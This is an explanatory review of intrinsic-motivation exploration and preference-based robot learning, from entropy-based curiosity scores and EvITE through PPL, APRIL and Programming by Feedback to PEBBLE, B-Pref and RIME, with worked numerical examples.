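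The controller was a small neural network with 112 weights. The program changed the weights at random, making larger changes when more than a fifth of them succeeded and smaller ones when fewer did. It restarted after 30 tries without improvement. Each evolutionary run tried 2,000 controllers over a total of 4 million steps, 400 times as many as the exploration phase in PEBBLE.

### The curiosity instinct and the discovery instinct

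Delarboulas and colleagues call the entropy of one controller's state visits the curiosity instinct. It doesn't depend on the order of the visits or on what earlier controllers did. A robot that cycles through the same four states 500 times in a corner scores 1.386, the same as one that spends 500 steps in each of four distant places. The team warned that curiosity can reward a robot for "dancing in front of a wall".

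Their other score, the discovery instinct, is the entropy of all visits by the current controller and its ancestors together. When the program creates an offspring, it passes on a list of the states found so far, with each one's centre and visit count. The offspring starts its grouping from this list, so its readings either add to inherited counts or create new states. Sebag (2019), in the lecture slides *Reinforcement Learning*, points out that the robot doesn't need to store its ancestors' trajectories. A list of 300 states takes 3,300 numbers, while the readings from a single ancestor's run would take 20,000.

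Suppose a parent spent 500 steps in each of states A, B, C and D:

| How the offspring spends its 2,000 steps | Curiosity | Discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 500 in each of A, B, C and D | 1.386 | 1.386 |
| 500 in each of four new states | 1.386 | 2.079 |
| All in one new state | 0 | 1.386 |

The discovery score is higher for an offspring that explores new states than for one that repeats its parent's behaviour, while the curiosity score is the same for both. But an offspring that stays in one new state gets the same discovery score as one that repeats everything its parent did.

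The discovery score works much like the visit counts of the bandit methods. If all $N$ visits so far have entropy $H$ and state $i$ has a share $p_i$ of them, one more visit to that state changes the entropy by about

$$\frac{-\ln p_i - H}{N}$$

If 2,000 visits are divided among four states in shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, another visit to a rare state raises the entropy by 0.0022, and another visit to the common state lowers it by 0.00007. Visits to a state stop raising the entropy $H$ once the state's share reaches $e^{-H}$, which is each state's share when all states are equally common.

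### Tests in two mazes

Delarboulas and colleagues ran both scores in a simulator, in two maze-like arenas that Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley had designed in 2008. The robot always started in the upper left corner. The researchers compared the two instincts with two older fitness functions:

- *Displacement* rewards a robot for driving fast and straight without coming close to obstacles.
- *Novelty*, Lehman and Stanley's own method, rewards a controller whose run ends far from where other runs ended. The robot must therefore know its position, which the instincts don't require.

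They divided each arena into squares and counted those that robots visited at least 2, 5 or 10 times, averaging over 11 evolutionary runs. They did this for the 100 best controllers and again for every controller that evolution had tried. In the medium arena, robots visited these shares of the squares at least 10 times:

| | 100 best controllers | All controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | 13.0% | 55.0% |
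| Discovery | 8.1% | 45.5% |
| Novelty | 21.0% | 49.2% |

All the controllers together cover more ground than the best 100, and the ranking of the methods also changes. Novelty produced the best final explorers. Curiosity covered the most ground when all controllers were counted, and its lead over novelty was about five standard errors, so it is unlikely to be luck. Discovery did worst when only the best 100 were counted, because these were mostly the last 100. They specialised in the places their ancestors had missed, which by then were little more than the corners.

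For an exploration phase in this arena, curiosity is the better choice if the robot stores the data from every controller it tries. If it keeps only the finished controllers, novelty is better, provided the robot can track its position.

In the other arena, which Lehman and Stanley called hard, curiosity caught up with novelty among the best 100 controllers and had a clearer lead when all controllers were counted. This arena is harder to cross, but its zones give quite different infra-red readings, whereas the medium arena repeats the same shapes. Curious robots also kept close to the walls, because open floor always gives the same readings and adds nothing to the entropy. Novelty-driven robots went into the open areas as well, but curious robots visited the chambers farthest from the start more often.

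These results show that the score can drive exploration with modest memory and computing power. Because the robot was simulated, the results don't show that evolving on board closes the gap between simulation and reality.

### EvITE: evolve first, then choose each action

The best controllers evolved for curiosity covered little of the medium arena, but evolving them produced a lot of data. In *Coupling Evolution and Information Theory for Autonomous Robotic Exploration*, Zhang and Sebag (2014) used such data to drive a different kind of controller, in a method they called EvITE.

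In its evolution phase, the program evolves controllers for 200 generations using the curiosity score and keeps the trajectories of the last generation's best controllers. It then groups the sensor readings into states and the motor commands into actions. For every state $i$ and action $j$, the program lists the states that came next. The entropy of that list, $Q(i,j)$, is high if the action has had many different results in that state.

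In the navigation phase, the evolved controllers no longer drive the robot. At each step, the program gives every action a score and takes the highest:

$$\text{score}(j \mid i) = (1-\alpha)\,Q(i,j) + \alpha\,\bigl(1 - P(i \mid i,j)\bigr)$$

Here $P(i \mid i,j)$ is the share of past tries of action $j$ in state $i$ after which the robot stayed in state $i$, and $\alpha$ is a weight between 0 and 1. The second term favours actions that change the robot's state.

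Suppose the robot faces a wall and $\alpha$ is 0.5. Driving forward has always left it facing the wall, so this action scores 0. Reversing has always led to the same other state and scores 0.5. Turning has led to two other states equally often, so its entropy is 0.693 and its score is 0.85, the highest of the three, and the robot turns.

When the robot reaches a state where no action has 500 recorded results yet, it acts at random instead of using this score. In familiar states, it spends 5% of its steps on the action it has chosen least often in its last 60 visits, to break loops such as repeating the same movements at a wall. The robot records every new result but keeps only the latest 500 for each pair of state and action.

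### EvITE against each phase alone

Zhang and Sebag simulated an e-puck, a small two-wheeled robot with eight infra-red sensors, in three arenas of 10,000 squares each. The "easy" arena was the hard one from 2010. They compared EvITE with the evolved curiosity controllers and with the navigation phase starting from empty lists. Each run lasted 2,000 epochs of 2,000 steps, and every epoch began from the same corner. The table gives the number of squares visited at least once, then at least twice, averaged over 15 runs:

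| Arena | Evolution alone | Navigation alone | EvITE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2,843 / 2,104 | 3,797 / 1,922 | 3,999 / 2,501 |
| Graph | 3,510 / 1,942 | 3,975 / 2,136 | 4,223 / 1,825 |
| Maze | 2,363 / 1,280 | 3,779 / 1,788 | 5,006 / 2,082 |

EvITE reached the most squares in every arena. In the maze, it visited 32% more squares than navigation alone and more than twice as many as the evolved controllers. In the easy arena, it visited only 5% more than navigation alone, a difference of less than two standard errors that could be due to chance. In the graph arena, it had the lowest number of squares visited at least twice.

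EvITE also had extra experience from the evolution phase. If each generation tried one controller for 2,000 steps, as in 2010, that phase took 400,000 steps, a tenth of what navigation used. Zhang and Sebag argue that navigation alone could not have made up the difference, because its coverage levelled off well below EvITE's. This is convincing for the maze, but they also report that in the easier arenas the areas covered by the two methods looked much the same after 2,000 epochs.

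They called only navigation "intrinsic motivation" and based it on work about learning progress. But the program uses the entropy of an action's results as a substitute for the accuracy of a transition model and doesn't measure progress, so EvITE's lead is not evidence against learning progress.

All the evolution took place in the easy arena, so the results in the graph arena and the maze also show whether early experience helps in a new place. In the maze it helped a lot. In further tests, for which Zhang and Sebag printed no figures, EvITE did only slightly better when it evolved in the arena it later explored. This is probably because a nearby wall looks the same to the sensors in any arena, and turning away from it has similar effects. Zhang and Sebag acknowledge that the arenas weren't very different. They suggest that a robot could gather its first data in a harmless arena before it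 enters a more hazardous one.

The evolved controllers also transferred, but unevenly. They visited more squares in the graph arena than in the arena where they had evolved, and fewer in the maze. In the maze, the records of the effects of actions were much more useful than the controllers that had produced them.

### Thresholds, growing lists and short-sighted sensors

The threshold $\varepsilon$ determines how different two readings must be to count as separate states. If it is too small, every reading is a new state, and if it is too large, all readings fall into one state. Evolution gets no guidance in either case. Delarboulas and colleagues recommended settings that give a few hundred states. They used 0.2 for curiosity and 0.4 for discovery, but did not report how other values would have changed the results. Four years later, EvITE used 450 for sensors and 3,000 for motors on a different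 robot. Experimenters have to choose the thresholds for each robot, and neither paper gives a rule for doing so.

The number of states can also grow very fast. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag grouped readings in a similar way with a threshold of 0.45, which kept the total below 1,000. They noted that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of independent ways the readings vary. Halving the threshold creates about 8 times as many states if the readings vary in three ways, and about 1,000 times as many if they vary in ten. Camera images vary in far more ways, so a designer would first have to compress them into a few numbers.

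No threshold helps if the sensors give the same readings in different places. The infra-red sensors in the 2011 experiments reached only 6 centimetres, so all positions far from a wall looked alike. Suppose the robot in the eleven-cell corridor senses only whether it is touching the left wall, the right wall or neither, and entropy is calculated from these readings alone. A robot that walks from cell 0 to cell 10 spends nine of its eleven moments touching neither wall, and its entropy is 0.60. One that shuffles between cells 0 and 1 scores 0.69, so evolution would keep it over the walker. If the robot could recognise each cell, the walker would score 2.40 and evolution would keep the walker instead.

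EvITE has a similar problem. When the robot turns in open space, a wall may or may not come into range, depending on the robot's actual position. The program has no access to that position, so it records the action's results as unpredictable and gives the action a high score.

Real randomness is a problem for both methods too. A single faulty reading in 2,000 steps adds only about 0.004 to the entropy, so occasional errors do little harm. But a robot parked in front of a light that flickers evenly through 50 states scores 3.91, while one that patrols 40 different places scores at most 3.69. Sebag lists this noise trap among the method's limitations. In EvITE, an action with two equally likely outcomes keeps an entropy of 0.693 however often the robot tries it.

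High entropy alone also doesn't give the robot a transition model. The counts show how long it spent in each state, but not which state followed which or what action came between them. A robot that always goes from A to B to C to D scores 1.386, and so does one that visits the four at random, although only the first robot's next state is predictable. A robot may also visit many states and still leave many actions untried, because a controller of this type gives the same motor command whenever it gets the same readings. In the corridor, a robot that always walks right passes through every cell but learns only ten of the twenty facts.

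EvITE builds a partial model by dividing the entries in its lists by their totals, which gives an estimated probability for each next state, as in R-max. However, the program uses these estimates only to score the next action. It doesn't plan a route to a distant state for which it has little data, and it can't aim for a state that a person might want.

Both papers end by suggesting that a person take part. Delarboulas and colleagues proposed asking the designer for preferences among the behaviours the robot had found. A year later, Akrour and colleagues built such a system, which used the entropy score to pick the first behaviour to show.

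## The first preference learners that prepared before asking, 2011 to 2017

Akrour and colleagues expected people to find random robot controllers dull and hard to rank, so their 2011 system, Preference-based Policy Learning, looked for two varied behaviours before it showed a person anything. Over the next three years, the same group at Inria and the University of Paris-Sud built programs that instead started with a transition model and could plan new behaviours without running the robot between questions.

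The group wanted to train swarms of small robots without a simulator. The computation needed to simulate a swarm grows faster than the number of robots, and real robots differ slightly from one another, which makes the simulation inaccurate. People can't easily show a swarm robot what to do, and they often don't know what each robot should do for the whole swarm to reach its goal. But they can usually tell which of two attempts is better. The group hoped to train a robot with between a few dozen and a couple of hundred such judgments.

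### Choosing the first two behaviours

After each run, the program works out what share of the time the robot spent in each sensory-motor state, as in the entropy method of 2010. It then chooses the opening pair from a set of candidate policies. The policy with the highest entropy goes first. The second is the policy that differs most from it, according to this formula:

$$\Delta = \frac{a+b-c}{\sqrt{a+c}\,\sqrt{b+c}}$$

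Here $a$ is the number of states that only the first policy visited, $b$ is the number that only the second visited, and $c$ is the number that both visited. If $a=4$, $b=3$ and $c=2$, the difference is $5/(\sqrt6\cdot\sqrt5)$, or about 0.91. The difference is −1 when the policies visit exactly the same states, and 2 when they visit equally many states but share none.

The pair should be easy to rank, and the answer should be informative about many states. The formula doesn't quite achieve this, because a policy that visits very few states makes the denominator small and the score large. Suppose the high-entropy policy visits 100 states, including the one where every run starts. A partner that leaves the starting state and finds 99 new ones scores 1.97, while one that never leaves it scores 9.8. A person could easily rank an idle robot against a busy one, but the program would learn little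 about which of the busy robot's states matter.

### From the first answer to the next demonstration

Once the person has ranked the pair, the program gives each sensory-motor state a weight. To score a run, it multiplies each state's weight by the share of time the robot spent in that state and adds up the results. If the robot spent 60% of one run facing a wall and 40% on open floor, and the person preferred a run with 20% and 80%, weights of −1 for the wall and +1 for the floor would fit the ranking, because the runs would score −0.2 and 0.6. The robot can use the same weights to score new runs without asking anyone.

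A state that no demonstration has reached has a weight of zero, so this score does not reward the robot for reaching new states. The program therefore adds a diversity bonus, which is the smallest $\Delta$ between the new run and any earlier demonstration, multiplied by an adjustable factor. The factor rises when a demonstration improves on the earlier ones and falls otherwise. The robot tries many candidate policies by itself, and the program shows the person the one with the highest total.

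Akrour and colleagues proved that this works in a corridor much like the eleven-cell one, where the person prefers whichever policy gets farther to the right. A policy there lists a direction for each of the $N$ cells, and the program makes new candidates by flipping each direction with probability $1/N$. A candidate gets exactly one cell farther than the best policy so far with probability at least $1/(eN)$, where $e \approx 2.718$. For 11 cells, that bound is about one in 30, so the robot needs at most about 300 candidates on average to reach the far end.

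### A maze and a pair of robots

The group tested the method in a simulator for reproducibility. The robot's policy was a neural network with 121 weights. A scripted teacher ranked the demonstrations, and the results are averages over 41 runs.

One task was to cross a maze within 2,000 steps, about twice as many as a robot would need if it made no wrong turns. The teacher preferred a robot that got closer to the goal or reached it sooner. Preference-based Policy Learning reached the goal after 39 demonstrations on average. A version that searched using the teacher's judgments without learning a score from them needed 140.

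In the other task, two robots with the same policy explored an arena together. The teacher counted the tiles that either robot visited while the two were close. The task was difficult because most policies made the robots wander apart. The method needed about a tenth as many demonstrations on this task as the version without a learned score.

To achieve these savings, the robot needed many runs that the person never saw. In the maze, it tried at least 140 candidate policies to find the first pair of demonstrations and 70 more before each new one, for a total of about 2,700 runs, or 5.5 million steps, by the 39th demonstration. The version without a learned score used 280,000 steps if it ran each of its 140 policies once. On that assumption, the method used about 51,000 extra robot steps for each demonstration it saved. At ten steps a second, the unseen runs would take about six days and save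 a person between five and six hours of watching.

Choosing the opening pair carefully made almost no difference. When the researchers started from random policies instead, the results in the maze were the same after the first demonstrations. In the two-robot task, the chosen pair may have made the final results slightly worse.

There are several possible reasons. The diversity bonus makes the robot explore between questions, which soon corrects a poor start. The formula also favors policies that visit few states, which may have produced uninformative partners. Most importantly, the scripted teacher did not get bored or confused. It could measure which of two robots had come closer to the goal even when both behaved dully, and in the maze it called a tie only if the difference was under 50 units of distance or 50 steps. So the experiment couldn't show whether the special start helps real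 people.

Exploring without any preferences worked only on a very small problem. On a grid of 16 cells, novelty search, which looks for behaviours unlike earlier ones, found an optimal policy by about the 20th demonstration, while Preference-based Policy Learning took about 30. But in the maze, novelty search did worse than both methods that used the teacher's judgments.

### APRIL chooses informative demonstrations

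In the 2011 system, the person placed each new demonstration in a ranking of all the earlier ones. A ranking of 39 demonstrations gives the program 741 ordered pairs. The person can produce it with fewer comparisons, but may still need up to 171, even when finding each place by repeatedly halving the ranking.

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, reduced this to one comparison per demonstration, between the new run and the best one so far. They also changed how the program picks the new run. The 2011 program used a single set of weights, but many other sets usually fit the person's answers equally well. APRIL considers all of them and looks for the run $u$ with the highest expected utility of selection:

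$$EUS(u) = \mathbb{E}_w\bigl[\max(\langle w,u\rangle,\ \langle w,u_{\text{best}}\rangle)\bigr]$$

Here $w$ is a set of weights that fits the answers so far, $u_{\text{best}}$ is the best run so far, and $\langle w,u\rangle$ is the score of run $u$ under weights $w$. The formula takes the larger of the two scores because the person will keep whichever run is better.

For example, there might be only two possible sets of weights, both equally likely, with the best run so far scoring 0.5 under either. A candidate run that scores 0.6 under both sets has a value of 0.6. A riskier candidate scores 0.9 under one set and 0.1 under the other. If the other set is right, the person still has the old run, so the riskier candidate's value is the average of 0.9 and 0.5, which is 0.7. The program therefore shows the riskier run, and the person's answer also reveals which set of weights is right.

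The exact calculation was too slow, so the group approximated it. In an artificial test, the approximation got worse as the number of states grew from 10 to 100, and picking runs at random became more competitive.

They then tried APRIL on two standard problems. In one, a car must climb a mountain. In the other, the program chooses drug doses over 12 months to keep a patient's tumour small and the treatment's toxicity low. They compared APRIL with inverse reinforcement learning, which learns a reward from an expert's demonstration of the task. Inverse reinforcement learning found an optimal policy after two iterations on the cancer problem and seven on the mountain car. APRIL matched this after about 15 comparisons on each, without an expert demonstration. The teacher was again scripted, and every answer was correct.

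APRIL did not need a transition model, but it still had to run each candidate to determine its behavior. When noise made outcomes vary in the cancer problem, it averaged over 11 simulated treatments per candidate. Such runs are easy in a simulator, but choosing better questions would require a physical robot to drive more between them.

### A robot with a ready-made model

A transition model removes most of that driving. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag used one in *Interactive Robot Education* in 2013, with an e-puck robot that had to approach another robot whose lights were on. They defined five actions and 16 states by hand. One state meant "nothing in sight", and the others were based on the distance and direction of the lights in the camera image. They also gave the program a transition matrix, a table of the probabilities of each next state, but they don't describe how they obtained it.

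There are $5^{16}$, or about 150 billion, ways to assign one of five actions to each of 16 states. With the matrix, the program can search them without moving the robot:

1. It draws 50 sets of weights that are plausible given the person's answers.
2. For each set, it computes the best policy with a standard planning algorithm.
3. It predicts how that policy would divide its time among the states, and adjusts the weights and replans as long as the expected utility of selection rises.
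4. The robot performs the best policy found, for 80 steps, and the person says whether it was better or worse than the best one before.

In all five trials, the robot reached its goal after five judgments, or 400 steps of demonstrations. Almost all the time went into the demonstrations. In one trial, the teacher, who was one of the researchers, made a mistake on the third judgment. This misled the robot, but it recovered one demonstration later.

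The program could recover because it allowed for human error. In its model, the person prefers the better of two runs with probability $\tfrac12 + z/(2\delta)$ when the true difference $z$ between them is below a threshold $\delta$, and always when $z$ is larger. With a threshold of 0.5, a difference of 0.1 gives 60% correct answers. The threshold is unknown, so the program averages over all values up to a maximum $M$. A larger $M$ makes it treat the person's answers as less reliable.

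In a simulated grid of 25 cells, the group found that a scripted teacher of fixed competence made more mistakes when the program assumed a higher error rate. A program that assumes more errors learns slowly, so it keeps showing poor runs that are hard to tell apart, and the teacher gets more of them wrong. Akrour and colleagues concluded that the start is the most delicate stage. Yet the first run their program showed was random, although the matrix would have let it plan something more varied.

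A model also doesn't guarantee success. *On-board Robot Interactive Training*, by Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, describes what appears to be the same e-puck experiment, along with an earlier version of the grid test. After 60 judgments, only 75% of the simulated runs had reached the target behaviour. The group blamed the program's rough approximation of the possible weights and the teacher's rule, which compared how soon or how closely a run approached the goal but not how long it stayed there.

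### Estimating the model from random samples

In 2013, the researchers supplied the transition matrix. In *Programming by Feedback*, Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014) had the program estimate this matrix from transitions, or triplets, that it had before asking its first question.

They tried this on the same grid, on a Nao, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall that had to reach a given posture such as a raised hand, and on a simulated pole that had to stay upright on a cart. A fourth task, riding a bicycle, used a full simulator. The table puts these results beside the earlier ones:

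| Task | What the program could use | Demonstrations judged |
|---|---|---|
| Maze, 2011 | No model; at least 140 trial runs | 39 |
| Mountain car and cancer treatment, 2012 | No model for planning; simulated trial runs | about 15 |
| e-puck, 2013 | Ready-made matrix for 16 states | 5 |
| Grid with 25 cells, 2014 | 1,000 triplets | 30 |
| Nao with 13 states, 2014 | 1,000 triplets | 10 |
| Nao with 20 states, 2014 | 1,000 triplets | 24 |
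| Pole on a cart, 2014 | 33,000 triplets | 2 |
| Bicycle, 2014 | Full simulator | 15 |

We can't tell from these numbers how many questions a model saves, because the tasks differ and none of the papers compares the same learner with and without a model. Balancing the pole took only two judgments, against about 15 queries for a method that Aaron Wilson and colleagues published in 2012. But the researchers described each run with just nine features, one of which lay close to the balanced position, so the program mostly had to learn that this feature mattered.

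On the grid, by contrast, the program took 30 answers, even though it had a model and could plan a route to any cell its data covered. Five correct yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one of 25 cells if each question can halve the possibilities. Akrour and colleagues blamed the way the program described the runs. It recorded how long the agent spent in each cell but not which cells were neighbours, so an answer about one cell gave no information about whether the person wanted the agent in the cells next to it.

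### How to collect the triplets

The 2014 triplets were random, and the paper doesn't explain how the Nao got into the states where it took its actions. With 20 states and 3 actions, there are 60 combinations, so 1,000 evenly spread triplets cover each about 17 times. The omission matters because such even coverage is easy to get if someone can put the robot into any posture.

The task is much harder if the robot has to reach the target by acting at random. In the 20-state version, the target was at least ten actions from the start. If only one sequence of ten actions leads there, a robot acting at random performs it on average once in 59,049 attempts. In 1,000 steps, it would almost certainly never reach the target, and the program couldn't plan a route to a state missing from its data.

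A robot that explored deliberately could do better. If its actions always had the same results and no state were more than ten actions from the start, it could repeatedly follow a known route to a state and try one new action there. It would cover all 60 combinations of state and action in at most 660 steps.

Several methods for such exploration already existed. The robot could have followed its learning progress, as in R-IAC, looked for high sensory-motor entropy, or favoured rarely tried actions, as in UCRL2. In its papers from 2011 to 2014, the group didn't test any of these as a way to learn the transition model. In the 2011 system, entropy only helped to choose which behaviour to show first. *Programming by Feedback* mentions intrinsic motivation, but uses the term for the rule that picks the next demonstration.

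The papers also didn't test the same model on a series of tasks. The 2011 paper suggests that a robot could keep using what it had learned from a person's preferences, for instance to adjust its policy as its motors wear out. That would reuse knowledge of the task rather than the knowledge of the environment that a transition model provides.

### Exploring the environment and the preferences separately

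In their 2017 survey, Wirth and colleagues sorted preference learners by how they explore these two unknowns. Most learners use a single method for both, which the survey calls homogeneous exploration. They vary the agent's behaviour to learn about the environment and assume that this will also produce useful questions. In heterogeneous exploration, the learner uses one method to explore the environment and another to explore the person's preferences. The survey puts the systems of 2011, 2012 and 2014 in the heterogeneous group.

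The survey also separates undirected exploration, which relies on random variation, from directed exploration, which targets whatever is most uncertain. By its account, directed methods usually work better when a policy has few adjustable settings, but they don't scale well to policies with many.

Heterogeneous exploration requires the agent to produce new trajectories for several policy updates before each question, as the maze robot did with its 70 candidates. According to the survey, the 2014 system avoids this by reusing old samples, but those samples have to exist in advance, "which is unrealistic in many scenarios". Riad Akrour, the lead author of the 2014 paper, was also one of the survey's four authors.

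The survey doesn't list those scenarios, but the Nao example suggests one, a robot that nobody can place in arbitrary states. Another is a machine that could break while collecting random data. The objection is weaker for a simulated pole, where 33,000 steps are only 11 times the length of one demonstration. An exploration phase partly answers the objection, because the agent can collect the samples itself, so no one has to prepare a data set.

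Other researchers avoided using a model. *Model-Free Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2016) argues that earlier methods for continuous control needed a known or estimated model, which is often unavailable and hard to learn. Its algorithm improves a random policy directly and limits how much the policy can change in each update. This makes the randomness fade slowly, so the trajectories stay varied.

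### Relying on the randomness of the policy

Christiano and colleagues also relied on randomness for exploration in 2017. Their policies sample each action from a probability distribution, so two runs of the same policy differ. The survey classifies this as undirected exploration. It needs no separate phase or transition model, and the same steps train the policy and supply the clips shown to the person.

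However, the clips show only variations on what the policy already does. In the eleven-cell corridor, a policy that goes right 90% of the time ends a ten-step run in cell 10 about 35% of the time. An untrained policy almost never gets there, so random variation helps mainly once the policy is roughly correct.

The 2017 program picks its queries from past trajectories instead of designing them. In his lecture *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback*, Akrour (2024) describes this as one of the concessions that made preference learning work with deep neural networks. He says that deep methods still needed more than 500 answers, orders of magnitude more than the older systems that planned their demonstrations. He considers this unrealistic, and notes that when several people share the work, the agent no longer learns one person's preferences.

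The systems differed less in human time than in the number of answers. The 700 answers for a simulated robot in 2017 took less than an hour. If the maze robot of 2011 took ten steps a second, its 39 demonstrations would take 130 minutes to watch. The tasks were also very different. The planning systems that needed the fewest judgments worked with 13 to 25 states or a handful of features, often chosen by hand, while the Atari agents learned from screen images.

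In the same lecture, Akrour suggested adding an exploration phase before the first query, citing work on artificial curiosity by Schmidhuber and by Oudeyer and colleagues. He also suggested that reusing transition data with a learned model might reduce the number of steps his later work needed, but he put a question mark after the idea.

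## Pretraining deep agents to visit varied states, 2018 to 2026

In 2010, a program could measure the entropy of a robot's sensor readings by sorting them into a few hundred groups and counting how many fell into each. A simulated robot with dozens of joint angles and speeds would need far too many groups. For such robots, researchers needed a way to estimate entropy without counting and a way to train a neural-network policy to increase it.

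*Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2018), by Elad Hazan, Sham Kakade and colleagues, addressed the first problem. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm needs a fixed reward for each state, but the value of a visit changes with past visits, as it did for the discovery instinct. Their method therefore works in rounds. In each round, the program estimates the share $p(s)$ of time that all its policies so far spend in each state $s$, and rewards each state by roughly $-\ln p(s)$. It then trains a new policy for that reward and adds it to the collection.

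Suppose the agent spends 80% of its time in one room and 20% in another. The rewards for the rooms are then 0.22 and 1.61, so the next policy goes to the second room and stays there. If the agent uses this new policy in three runs out of eight and the old one in the other five, it divides its time equally between the rooms.

### Distance to the nearest neighbours

In 2021, Hao Liu and Pieter Abbeel used a simpler reward for pretraining, based on an older statistical estimate of entropy. The program looks up how far the current state is from its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the stored states. If $d$ is that distance, about $k$ of the $N$ stored states lie within a ball of radius $d$, so the density of visits there is about $k$ divided by $N$ times the ball's volume. In a space of $q$ dimensions, the volume is a constant $c$ times $d^q$, which gives

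$$-\ln \hat p(s) = \ln\frac{N c\, d^q}{k} = q \ln d + \text{constant}$$

For a given $N$ and $k$, only $\ln d$ differs between states. In PEBBLE, Lee and colleagues divide $\ln d$ by a running estimate of its standard deviation and use the result as the intrinsic reward.

The table works this out, before that division, for five states on a line:

| Position | Distance to nearest | Reward, $k=1$ | Distance to second nearest | Reward, $k=2$ |
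|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.1 | −2.30 | 0.2 | −1.61 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.30 | 0.1 | −2.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | −2.30 | 0.2 | −1.61 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | −1.61 | 0.3 | −1.20 |
| 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.47 | 1.8 | 0.59 |

The isolated state at 2.0 gets the highest reward with either value of $k$. If the agent then visits 2.05, the reward for 2.0 drops to −3.00 with $k=1$, lower than the reward for any state in the crowded part of the line. With $k=2$ it drops only to 0.47. A larger $k$ therefore gives the agent a reason to return to a place it has seen only once or twice.

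This method needs no threshold for grouping states, but the units of measurement matter. If a joint's speed varies between −10 and 10 and its angle between −1 and 1, the distance depends mostly on speed, and the agent has little reason to vary the angle. Random readings remain a problem because a flickering light, for example, keeps producing states far from all the others. The lookup also gets slower as the store grows. When Liang and colleagues kept a similar reward throughout training, they compared each state with a random sample of 512 stored states instead of all of them.

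### PEBBLE, step by step

PEBBLE puts this reward in front of the preference loop of 2017:

1. *Explore.* The agent acts for 10,000 steps with only the nearest-neighbour reward. The program stores every transition and trains the policy as it goes.
2. *Ask.* The program cuts pairs of segments out of the stored behaviour and asks which is better. After the opening round, it favours pairs for which the reward model's prediction is close to 50%. A human trainer sees each segment as a one-second clip.
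3. *Fit the reward model.* Three neural networks learn from the answers through the Bradley-Terry formula. Their outputs always lie between −1 and 1.
4. *Relabel.* The program replaces the reward on every stored transition with the new model's score.
5. *Train the policy.* Soft actor-critic, an algorithm that can learn from experience collected by earlier policies, trains on old and new transitions together. The program then returns to step 2.

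Relabelling is necessary because the reward model keeps changing. The first version of the model might score a stumble at 0.8, and later answers might lower that to −0.2. If the stored experience kept the old score, the policy would keep learning to stumble. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem in 2017 by using algorithms that discard old experience, but their agents needed many more steps as a result.

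In PEBBLE's exploration phase, soft actor-critic trains a policy and a network that estimates an action's long-run reward. The phase also stores the agent's transitions, but it doesn't train a model to predict the next state. So, like the 2017 system, PEBBLE can only show the person what the agent has already done.

On two of the walking and running tasks, the program's questions came in ten rounds, 20,000 steps apart. The exploration phase took up about a twentieth of the whole period and supplied all the clips for the first tenth of the questions.

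### Results with and without pretraining

Lee and colleagues used a scripted teacher to test PEBBLE on three simulated robots that had to walk or run, and on six tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a door or sweeping a ball into a hole. With 1,400 answers, the walking and running robots did as well as robots trained with soft actor-critic on the true reward. Preference PPO, the researchers' updated version of the 2017 system, fell short of PPO trained on the true reward even with 2,100 answers.

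On the arm tasks, PEBBLE again matched training on the true reward but needed far more answers. The budgets ranged from 2,500 to 10,000 answers on four of the tasks and reached 50,000 on the other two. At three to five seconds each, 50,000 answers would take a person 42 to 69 hours.

The researchers tested the effect of removing pretraining on only one task, in which a four-legged robot has to walk. Each version used 1,400 answers and was run ten times. Relabelling alone improved the results a great deal. Adding pretraining made the robot learn faster and raised its final performance. The paper plots this gain as a curve but doesn't give a number for it. Every curve includes the 10,000 exploration steps, so the comparison is fair in that respect.

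Lee and colleagues attribute the gain to the varied behaviour, which they say lets the teacher shape a better reward. Their test can't confirm this, because pretraining changes the first clips, the starting policy and the stored transitions at once. Stored transitions are not the whole explanation, because pretraining also improved Preference PPO, which can't reuse old transitions, on two of the three walking and running tasks. To separate the effects of the clips and the starting policy, researchers could show the teacher clips from a pretrained agent and then use the answers to train a policy that hasn't been pretrained.

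### Six ways to answer a question

The teacher in these tests never made a mistake. In the benchmark *B-Pref*, three of the same researchers and Anca Dragan compared this perfect teacher with five imperfect ones:

| Teacher | How the program answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Picks the clip with the higher total reward |
| Stoc | Picks at random, with the Bradley-Terry probabilities |
| Mistake | Picks like the oracle, then reverses one answer in ten |
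| Skip | Declines if neither clip earns enough reward |
| Equal | Calls it a tie if the totals are close |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of the clip |

The myopic teacher multiplies each step's reward by 0.9 for every step that follows it, so the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry about 65% of the weight. The limits for Skip and Equal are both a tenth of the current policy's average total reward over a clip's length, so they rise as the agent improves. If that average is 30, the Equal teacher calls any difference under 3 a tie.

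PEBBLE and Preference PPO did well when the answers were correct, but often did badly with the Stoc and Mistake teachers. On the four-legged robot, a teacher that sometimes declined to answer or called a tie was more useful to the learner than one that gave a definite answer to every question. Changing the timing of the questions made little difference. In most tasks, asking twice as many in the first round, while keeping the total the same, didn't help much.

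All the methods in *B-Pref* had pretraining, even those trained on the true reward, so the benchmark can't measure what pretraining contributes. Two of its six simulated teachers, Stoc and Equal, answer differently when two clips have close total rewards, but like the scripted teacher of 2011, none of the six simulates confusion at incoherent movement. If such movement confuses people, tests with these teachers underestimate the benefit of showing people more coherent behavior. But a robot that has learned only to reach unusual states may look just as incoherent to a person, and then the tests could overestimate the benefit of pretraining.

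### What gets lost when the questions start

The policy trains on one reward during exploration and a different one afterwards. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) found in *RIME* that performance dropped sharply after this switch on two walking tasks when 30% of the answers were wrong. PEBBLE keeps the pretrained policy but resets the network that estimates long-run reward. That network must relearn its estimates from a reward model trained on a few unreliable answers, and training the policy on these poor estimates soon erases what it learned while exploring.

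Their remedy is to train the reward model during the exploration phase as well, before anyone has answered a question. It learns to predict the intrinsic reward, rescaled to fit the model's output range:

$$r_{\text{norm}} = \frac{r_{\text{int}} - \text{mean}}{3 \times \text{standard deviation}}, \quad \text{cut off just inside } -1 \text{ and } 1$$

Nothing then changes abruptly when the questions begin, and the program can keep all three networks. The agent keeps seeking unusual states until the person's answers change the reward model. However, the model initially rewards novelty, a preference the person never expressed, so some of the answers are needed to correct it.

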